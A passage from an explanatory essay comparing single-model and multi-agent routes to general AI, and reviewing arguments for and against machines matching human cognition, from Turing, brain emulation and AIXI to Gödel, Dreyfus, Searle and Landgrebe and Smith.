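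|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 96.0% | 66% |
| Catches 90% of errors but also rejects 10% of good results | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 90% of errors and accepts all good results | 99.3% | 93% |
| Catches every error and accepts all good results | 99.8% | 98% |

Where the team checks its work affects how often it succeeds and how much it has to redo. If it checks only the finished job, catches 90% of failures and repeats the whole job once when it finds one, it succeeds 81% of the time. It also has to redo all ten steps to fix one mistake.

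The 20% row might describe a checker that is a copy of the worker. A model that misread a clause in a contract may well misread it again when it checks the work. It may also repeat the mistake on its second attempt, which would make even these figures too optimistic. Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks. Independent checking seems to be the best practical reason to prefer a collection of systems, provided they make different mistakes. Separately built models might not if they learned from much the same text.

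### A mathematical argument for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a theoretical proof that a system of specialised agents learns far more efficiently than a single model. They call such a system "agentic AI" and consider it a foreseeable path to AGI.

Part of the proof relies on the fact that a single model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all tasks. If each task has a different best setting, the model has to compromise between them and does worse than a specialist would.

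The rest concerns data. Let D be the number of dimensions of the whole problem, roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently. Let d be the number of dimensions in the hardest specialist's part of it, K the number of specialists and N the number of training examples. Leaving out constants, the errors are:

single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4 and K = 5, a single model needs 10²⁰ examples to reduce its error to 0.1. The specialists need (5 ÷ 0.1)⁴, or 6.25 million. The gap is so large because the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

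Liao and colleagues then extend the argument from agents that work separately to agents that pass results forward through a network. They multiply the success rates of the steps, as in the ten-step example, and conclude that designers should put checks after long chains and before critical decisions.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the tasks separate cleanly and that the router, which sends each input to a specialist, makes almost no mistakes. The proof also assumes that the specialists start with the division into five simple problems, while the single model has to learn a twenty-dimensional problem as if the division didn't exist. A single network that discovered the division during training would need far fewer examples. Liao and colleagues begin with a formula in which the error of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, depends on the task's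 own small number of dimensions. They use the large number only for the single model.

The argument about compromise has a similar weakness. It assumes that each task has a single best setting, at least locally. The argument about data assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples perfectly. A model that large could often avoid compromise by finding one setting that suits every task, because the input usually shows which task to do.

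Liao and colleagues do examine routing errors. The router makes more mistakes as the number of specialists grows, so they expect an intermediate number to work best, giving enough specialisation without too much routing. But the term in their formula that should fall as specialists are added, K × C ÷ N^(1/d) with C a constant, rises with K, the number of specialists. Their conclusion follows only if dividing the work more finely also makes each part simpler, which is plausible but a further assumption.

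They also discuss two facts that seem to count against them. Systems of many agents often fail in practice, which they blame on badly designed connections between the agents. Many single models also already use a "mixture of experts", in which each input goes to only a few of the model's internal subnetworks. They take the success of these models as support for routing to specialists, but it is at least as good a reason to think that one model can have the benefits of specialisation without handoffs between separate agents. The mathematics describes conditions under which specialists would win, but whether real tasks meet those conditions remains to be shown.

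### Which picture today's systems resemble

Alexander's example dates from 2019, when translating and playing Go took two different AIs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, says the report gave the impression that somebody would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. Developers instead built foundation models, which learn from very broad data and are then adapted to many uses. According to the essay, the report missed this. A commenter on the essay went further and saw AI heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

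After GPT-4 came out, part of the point was conceded by Drexler, who had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, when in fact one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This considerably weakened the claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Drexler still thought the services view fitted events quite well, because developers kept adapting general models to particular roles, and their generality made this easier. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler's essay from June 2025, extends the idea to models that direct specialised agents, and counts being a generalist as one more specialised role.

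Those agents are often not very specialised, according to Genewein and colleagues. A developer may instruct one copy of a general model to write code and another to criticise it, but both copies have the same underlying abilities, so the team gains mainly from working in parallel. If so, most of today's teams are closer to many copies of one general system than to the services Drexler described in 2019, even though people have organised them much as he suggested. The tools they use, such as calculators and search engines, are narrow in the old sense.

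Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its results: the network would routinely solve tasks that none of its members could solve alone, in enough different domains to count as general. That test would miss the difference between specialisation and extra effort, since ten copies of one model may solve a problem simply because they can try ten times as many approaches. A better experiment would add a team of copies to the comparison and give every arrangement the same tools and the same total computing budget. With 100 long tasks, many of them crossing several fields, the results might look like either of these invented columns:

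| Arrangement | Tasks solved if one general model is doing the work | Tasks solved if specialisation is doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 84 | 40 |
| Team of copies of that agent | 88 | 46 |
| Team of different specialists | 87 | 90 |

In the middle column, replacing the specialists with copies of one agent doesn't reduce the number of tasks completed, so the specialists' differences contributed nothing. In the right-hand column, it reduces the number by almost half. The computing budgets have to be equal because a team with ten times the computing power would probably do better whatever its structure. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of similar language models can achieve beyond what its members could do separately.

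### Oversight and concentration of power

If general capability arrives in a single model, its developer can test it before release, and a government knows which company to deal with. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most methods for making AI safe assume this situation. In a patchwork of agents, each might pass its own tests, yet the network could do things nobody had tested for. It would also be hard to say who was responsible for any harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in controlled markets, separated from the open internet and the real financial system, with safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network and outside regulation.

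Drexler is more optimistic about collections of specialised services, because developers can test each one separately, limit the information it receives and set competing services to find faults in one another's proposals. Ngo objects that a very powerful service is hard to make safe even on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Competition could also lead the services to merge. Once one AI gives better strategic advice than a chief executive and another carries it out better than the staff, a firm has little reason to keep the chief executive. The services may then become a single system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

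People might assemble the services into a general agent without waiting for competition to produce one. In a discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why they wouldn't do so as soon as they could. If they did, the period of separate services might be too short for anyone to prepare defences.

The owner of a single superhuman system would have a power that nobody else had. A collection of specialised systems could spread that power more widely, but having many agents doesn't guarantee this. Thousands of firms might sell specialised services that all run on adapted copies of one company's model or get their work through one company's orchestrator. That company could then raise prices for everyone, cut off a customer or change how every agent behaves.

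## The case that such AI is possible in principle

A single superhuman system and a network of specialists are both possible only if machines can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Six arguments bear on the claim that nothing in logic, physics or the limits of computation rules this out. They start from different facts, so rejecting a premise of one doesn't necessarily undermine the others.

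### A machine that can run any program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a long tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a short list of rules. One such machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the last digit and has two rules:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

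Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, and stops at 1100 (twelve).

Rules are text, so they can go on a tape too. Turing showed how to build one machine that reads any other machine's rules from its tape and does whatever that machine would do. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is such a universal machine, which is why it can run both a chess program and a tax program without new parts.

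The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a definite procedure with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that mathematicians have defined the idea precisely in several very different ways, and all the definitions cover the same calculations.

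The thesis is about procedures, not brains. Someone who recognises a friend's face isn't following steps that anyone could write down. The argument therefore needs a stronger, physical claim, that a computer can simulate any physical process with finite resources. Genewein and colleagues call this a widely accepted conjecture, though not an undisputed one. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate. With the physical claim, the argument runs:

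1. A universal machine can simulate any finite physical process as precisely as necessary.
2. A human brain is a finite physical process.
3. A person's answers in a cognitive task depend on what the brain does with the information it receives.
4. Therefore, a universal machine with enough memory and time could give answers as good as a person's.

Almost all the weight is on the first premise. It could be false, but nobody has yet found a physical process that breaks it.

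A simulation can copy a brain "as precisely as necessary" without predicting everything the person would do. Real brains are noisy, yet a person who can solve an equation today can usually solve it tomorrow. A simulation with errors no larger than that noise should be just as competent, even though its errors might grow until the simulated person ordered tea when the real one would have ordered coffee.

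The conclusion covers only behaviour. It also allows unlimited time, so the simulation might take a billion years to answer a question.

### The brain as a working example

A second argument starts from the fact that brains exist:

1. Human brains do every cognitive task that humans do.
2. Brains consist of ordinary matter and run on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb.
3. If ordinary matter can do something after growing in a womb, it can also do it after somebody has built it.
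4. Therefore, physics allows an artificial system to do every cognitive task that humans do.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. A critic would have to identify a property that brains acquire by growing and that manufacturing could never produce, and explain why cognitive tasks require it.

Unlike the argument from universal machines, this one doesn't assume that a computer can simulate the brain. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on physics no computer can simulate, somebody might still build a device that uses the same physics, though it wouldn't be a digital computer. The argument would then show that some artificial system could do every cognitive task humans can, but not that AI as engineers build it today could.

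How much the argument proves also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. A human brain shows that one system can match the median adult, but no single brain matches the best expert at every task. Only a group of people meets that standard. The brains of 10,000 leading specialists together use about 200 kilowatts. Their example shows that a collection of systems could cover every task at expert level, but not that one system could, or could do so on the 20 watts that one brain uses.

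An existing example also gives little guidance on how to make another. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but not how to build a fusion power station, what it would cost or when it would open.

### Copying a brain

One way to make another would be to copy the original in software. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument in 2010. In outline:

1. The human brain is a machine.
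2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, there will be AI, unless something such as a nuclear war prevents it.

Chalmers adds "before long", meaning within centuries rather than years, to the second premise and the conclusion. As a forecast, the argument depends mostly on the second premise. To show possibility in principle, it's enough that people *could* emulate a brain, so the argument then depends mostly on the first premise, understood as the claim that the brain's parts follow laws a computer can simulate.

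Brain emulation is attractive because researchers might be able to copy a brain without a theory of how it produces intelligence. But they would still have to know which details to copy, and neuroscientists don't yet know this.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both reproduce the original's outputs, but an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

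To build an emulation, researchers need to map a brain's wiring, record its activity and combine the two in a working model. The first two are at very different stages:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half of the neurons |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
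| Fruit fly | About 167,000 in a male | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients |

The largest connectome (a wiring map of a nervous system) to include a whole brain so far is the male fly's, which covers its brain and nerve cord. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, so it depends on automating nearly all of the work.

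Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, for people to check the computer's tracing.

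### What the fly models can do

A wiring map alone is not enough to reproduce a working brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are or how readily each neuron fires.

In 2024, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons without this information. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only the overall strength of the connections. They chose a strength at which stimulating the neurons that taste sugar made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model then got 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming right. This is good evidence that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does. Wiring may determine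 less in mammals, whose brains depend more on learning.

Public demonstrations are weaker evidence. In September 2026 people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

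Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading such behaviour can be. They connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the virtual body walked like a fly, because the trained network made up for the wrong brain. A lifelike walk is therefore no evidence that anyone has emulated a fly, though the source of the ability doesn't matter if the question is only whether a machine can walk.

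A better test is whether activity inside the model matches activity inside the animal. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), researchers presented a model in November 2026 that links the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that help steer its gait showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly change direction.

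*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that brain emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. It identifies the main obstacle as a lack of experimental data, not of computers or algorithms. The Allen Institute, which employs one of the report's contributors, says human brain emulation will happen eventually but is probably a few decades away.

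A Stanford project announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. But its main scanner measures blood flow and oxygen, which can't show what single neurons are doing. By the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, a model trained on such data would be a simulation.

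### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's other argument doesn't involve copying a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could produce it, people can too.
3. Therefore, people can produce AI, again unless something prevents it.

The second premise is the one that needs defending. Evolution had no goal or understanding. Animals varied at random, and the variants that left more offspring became more common. People can run the same kind of search on a computer, and they can also plan, borrow designs and reject bad ideas before building them. The argument suggests that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, a point the emulation argument only partly makes.

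The evolution of human intelligence doesn't show that a computer could carry out a similar search with a practical amount of computation. Natural selection acted on variations in vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and a computer that had to repeat all of this might never finish.

We also can't tell from our own case how lucky evolution was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in a trillion planets with life, anyone asking this question would see that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved on all of them. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it's poor evidence that doing so is easy.

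### Whether computers are fast enough

The argument from universal machines sets no limit on how long a simulation may take, and one that took a billion years would be useless. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts to estimate how fast a computer would have to be. The estimate is in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point.

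The main way to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain is to count the signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If modelling each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, modelling all of them takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOP/s).

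Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive but not conclusive.

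Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough computing power to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, does a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| If matching a brain takes | Blackwell Ultra chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/200 of a chip |
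| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Half a chip |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 50 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 500,000 |

The table assumes that the chips have enough memory and never wait for data, which is far from true for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one Blackwell Ultra is fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse's brain, but that the model needs 1–2 terabytes of memory and the chip has 0.288. At the same memory per neuron (15–30 kilobytes), a model of a human brain would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. An AI that did the same tasks without emulating a brain might need much less.

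The argument from computing power is then:

1. With the right program, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does.
2. Existing chips are faster than that.
3. Therefore, existing chips could run human-level AI if somebody had the right program.

The estimate depends on the condition "with the right program". Carlsmith assumes from the start that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle do any cognitive task a brain can, so the estimate isn't independent evidence for that. It does indicate that the computer probably wouldn't have to be impossibly large.

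A fast chip still needs a program. In machine learning, developers find the program by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Its developers already knew a training method that worked for pictures. Nobody can work out how much computation it would take to train a system to do every cognitive task humans can until they know which method would succeed.

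### An ideal agent that no computer can run

AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, is the nearest thing to a complete description of the right program. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. A program's starting probability halves with each extra bit of length. AIXI drops the hypotheses that its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward under those that remain.

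Imagine a machine with two levers, and suppose there are only three hypotheses about it:

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left lever always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 |
| The right lever always pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 |
| The levers take turns, starting with the left | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 |

AIXI pulls the left lever first, because it has a 9/11 chance of paying. If it pays, the second hypothesis is ruled out, and the first now has a probability of 8/9. AIXI pulls the left lever again. If it doesn't pay this time, only the third hypothesis is left, and AIXI alternates between the levers from then on without another mistake.

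The real AIXI does this with infinitely many hypotheses. No agent can expect to earn more on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, so AIXI by definition has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Other agents can still earn more than AIXI in particular environments, and the ranking, like the measure itself, depends on the choice of programming language.

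AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no program can do exactly what it does. To find out which hypotheses fit its observations, it would have to run every program, but some programs run for ever without producing the next prediction, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The theory therefore supports the possibility of general AI only indirectly:

1. AIXI is the best possible agent on average across all computable environments.
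2. Programs that a computer can run approximate AIXI, and they improve with more time and memory.
3. Therefore, computers can have general ability, and more computing power can increase it.

The second premise matters most, because an ideal can be well defined and still have no practical counterpart. For example, we can define a program that always determines whether any given program will eventually stop, but no such program can exist.

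AIXI has computable approximations, but they need a great deal of computation. The simplest ones try every program up to a certain length, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Trying every 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen letters of text, would take 40 million years at 10¹⁵ programs per second. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains how engines work but not how to build one.

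Genewein and colleagues see a possible link between AIXI and the way developers train language models. A model that learns to predict an enormous variety of text has to find short descriptions of the patterns in it, which is roughly what AIXI does with its hypotheses. Adding planning to such a predictor would follow AIXI's design. They consider this some reason to think that present methods could achieve a lot, but they call the arguments incomplete and don't rule out that those methods have fundamental shortcomings.

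AIXI's clearest contribution is to show that the idea of "an agent that can learn to do well across all computable environments" is not self-contradictory. How closely a machine of reasonable size can approximate such an agent is an engineering question.

### Beyond the human level

Brains are proof that human-level performance is physically possible, but no existing mind proves that a machine could far exceed people at virtually everything. The argument from universal machines doesn't prove this either, since it implies only that a computer could simulate a mind that capable if such a mind is physically possible.

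Emulation could also take AI somewhat beyond the human level. With 1,000 times as much computing power, an emulated brain might run 1,000 times as fast and do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Copies of it could also pool what they learned. However, a faster emulation of Einstein would still have his blind spots. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will stop near the human level, at least if collections of AI systems count.

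According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers argued in a 2009 talk that rapid progress beyond the human level requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can keep improving to get more intelligent results. He argued that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation is extendible. In brain emulation, a better scanner only makes a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning looks more promising because developers have often got better systems by training larger networks on more data, but that improvement may not continue indefinitely.

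Even a superintelligence would face limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, illustrated here with simple examples:

| Limit | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | There are ceilings on how fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute and how much information fits in a space, and a minimum energy for erasing a bit | A signal takes at least 1/15 of a second to reach the other side of the Earth along its surface |
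| Real time | Some experiments can't be simulated accurately enough and have to run at their own speed | A test of whether a drug works for ten years may take ten years |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make, and the rest take time and energy | A perfect design for a bridge still needs steel |
| Ignorance | Measurements are incomplete and imprecise | If forecasting errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise add only about 20 days |
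| Complexity | Some problems grow much faster than computers do | If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more items |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution | No program can tell for every program whether it will stop |

The limits from computational complexity are often less restrictive than they look, because they usually concern exact answers and the hardest cases of a problem. A delivery company, for example, only needs a good route through the towns it serves.

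None of the six is a barrier at the human level, since brains are subject to all of them and still do human tasks. Some leave a lot of room to exceed that level. The fastest nerve signals, for example, travel at about 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light. In other cases, a lack of intelligence may not be what limits people. If medical progress depends mainly on waiting for the results of long trials, a mind far better than ours might not speed it up much. Genewein and colleagues say it isn't easy to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a complete human brain.

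## The case that such AI is impossible or intractable

Some critics use logic and computational complexity, which also limit what any superintelligence could do, to argue that machines can't match people. Others argue that a computer can't contain human skill or understanding, or that nobody can model a mind well enough to build one.

These arguments reach conclusions of very different strength. A task is impossible for computers if no program could ever do it. It is intractable in the worst case if programs can do it but every one takes far too long on some inputs. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match seems to be intractable in this sense, although many maps are easy. A task can also have a fast program that nobody could find by learning from data. For example, a program that encrypts messages with a secret key may be short and quick, but someone who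 sees only messages and their encrypted versions has no practical way to work out how to encrypt the next one.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models into these three kinds and two more: that the networks can't represent the skill, and that human language isn't a computational process. Many of the doubts are claims about learning.

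### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check any proof. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then there is a true statement of arithmetic that it can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, G, which amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system contained a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which is the opposite of G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

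The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician can establish.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so what it proves are the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent, the machine can never prove the system's G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
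5. So the machine doesn't match the mathematician after all, and neither does any other machine.

Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and used it to argue that brains rely on physics no computer can simulate. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be a computation in some wider sense, but not one a Turing machine could carry out.

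Most critics reject step 4. The reasoning about G shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. But the system is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, and that description might run to billions of lines. Even experts can be wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

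Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 1 = 2. But a machine could also correct its slips. Lucas also thought that anyone who presents a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, and that the mathematician can then take their word for it. This is a good move in a debate, but the machine's defender can answer that the machine is probably consistent and that nobody can prove it.

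Another reply, by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, applies the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't assert it without contradiction. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

In 1951, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. This conclusion still stands, and someone who believes people are machines can accept the second option.

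Lucas's argument implies only that a machine can't establish the truth of its own G, a task unlikely to be part of any job. It doesn't rule out ordinary mathematical research, since a machine can find any proof that a formal system contains. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, often in a form that a proof checker could verify, so those results are consistent with Lucas's argument. But they are strong evidence against the looser idea, which many readers took from Penrose, that discovering deep mathematics needs an insight no computer can have.

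### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books that only beginners rely on rules. He rejected the assumption that every skill consists of rules that the skilled person follows without noticing. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed because an instructor said to, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the slope and the traffic, and usually can't state a rule that covers them all.

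A programmer who tries to write down the missing rules faces a regress. "Don't pull out until the road is clear" needs a rule for what counts as clear, that rule needs exceptions for parked cars, and those exceptions need exceptions of their own. Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because their bodies, needs and lifetime's experience of a culture make what matters in a situation stand out to them.

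The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is the problem of working out what an event changes and what it leaves unchanged. If somebody moves a chair, a person doesn't have to check whether Paris is still in France. Solving the problem exactly is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy points out that Fodor never claimed people always solve it exactly, so it doesn't follow that a machine would have to.

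Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of that time. The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense, the Cyc project, began in 1984, and decades of entering facts and rules by hand didn't produce a generally competent system. But programs can succeed without imitating human skill. Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program in 1967, and 30 years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does.

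Learned systems did more to change the argument. To train a network to recognise faces, engineers supply examples rather than write rules for what a face looks like, and training adjusts millions of numbers until the network gets the examples right. The finished network still follows rules in one sense, but they are rules about arithmetic rather than about noses and eyes. Learned systems therefore don't refute Dreyfus's claim about skill and written rules, but the claim no longer shows that machines can't have the skill.

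In a new 1992 introduction to the book, Dreyfus replied that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of what is relevant, which depends on having a human kind of body and life. This suggests that a system without a body should fail at everyday common sense. In one old test, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying, and the reader must say whether he ate it. But language models answer such questions easily, apparently because people have written down so much of what they know from having bodies.

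Some know-how may never have been written down. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain why. A model trained only on text might well miss the signs, but developers could add video, sensor readings and the outcomes of thousands of cases. Whether that would be enough depends on the data, and Dreyfus's argument does not show that it couldn't be.

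### The Chinese room

The hamburger story also appears in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), because a program of the time could answer questions about it. Searle asked whether the program understood the story. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out other characters as the book instructs and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing the person lacks, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

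The best-known reply is that the person is only part of a system, which includes the book, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think that one head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker would have no access to the ability to understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether the reply succeeds.

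Whether the Chinese room understands Chinese doesn't affect which tasks AI can do. Searle assumes from the start that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, and the thought experiment wouldn't work otherwise. His argument therefore doesn't imply that there is any task machines can't do. He also accepted that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could understand.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a similar argument in 2020, but theirs includes a prediction. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other, without ever seeing the things they write about. Then one of them is chased by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has learned only the form of language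 and not its meaning. Guerzhoy finds two claims in their paper. The first is that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle, and the second is that a model can't learn how the world works from text alone. Today's language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which is evidence against the second claim, but no performance could refute the first, just as none could refute Searle's argument.

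### Minds as systems that mathematics can't model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline:

1. The only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human mind and brain in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
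3. The mind and brain form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore, nobody can engineer AGI.

In a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, the parts and the ways they interact keep changing, and the same event can have different effects in different surroundings. The system's past behaviour is therefore a poor sample of its future behaviour. The solar system is not complex in this sense, because its few large bodies obey the same equations for centuries, and astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead. But someone who records 10,000 conversations doesn't know what people will say next year, because speakers invent words, change their aims and alter the meaning of earlier remarks as they go. Machine learning finds patterns in a sample, so Landgrebe and Smith expect it to fail wherever no sample represents what comes next.

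Their first premise is the weakest. Chess programs beat every human player without emulating anyone's brain, and it isn't clear why the same couldn't be true of other tasks. The second premise also requires too much, since a simulation can be competent without predicting what a particular person would do. A good weather model can generate three months of realistic weather, though no model can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now.

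The point about changing systems is stronger, because it applies to any system that learns from data, whether or not it imitates a brain. But people also have only the past to learn from. If a person can follow a joke that nobody has told before, then past experience contains enough to go on, at least for the right kind of learner. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that computers can run only mathematical models, and that a person isn't one. The dispute then becomes whether a computer can simulate the brain's physics closely enough. Scientists' difficulty in modelling complex systems is good evidence that such a simulation would be hard to write, but not that none could exist.

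The argument predicts that machines will never hold an open-ended conversation as people do. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text with a human and a machine at once for five minutes, then decide which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. A working relationship that lasted a year, with new colleagues, new slang and shared memories, would test the argument better than a five-minute chat. A model whose training stopped before that year began might do badly, but that would be a reason to build systems that keep learning.

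### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

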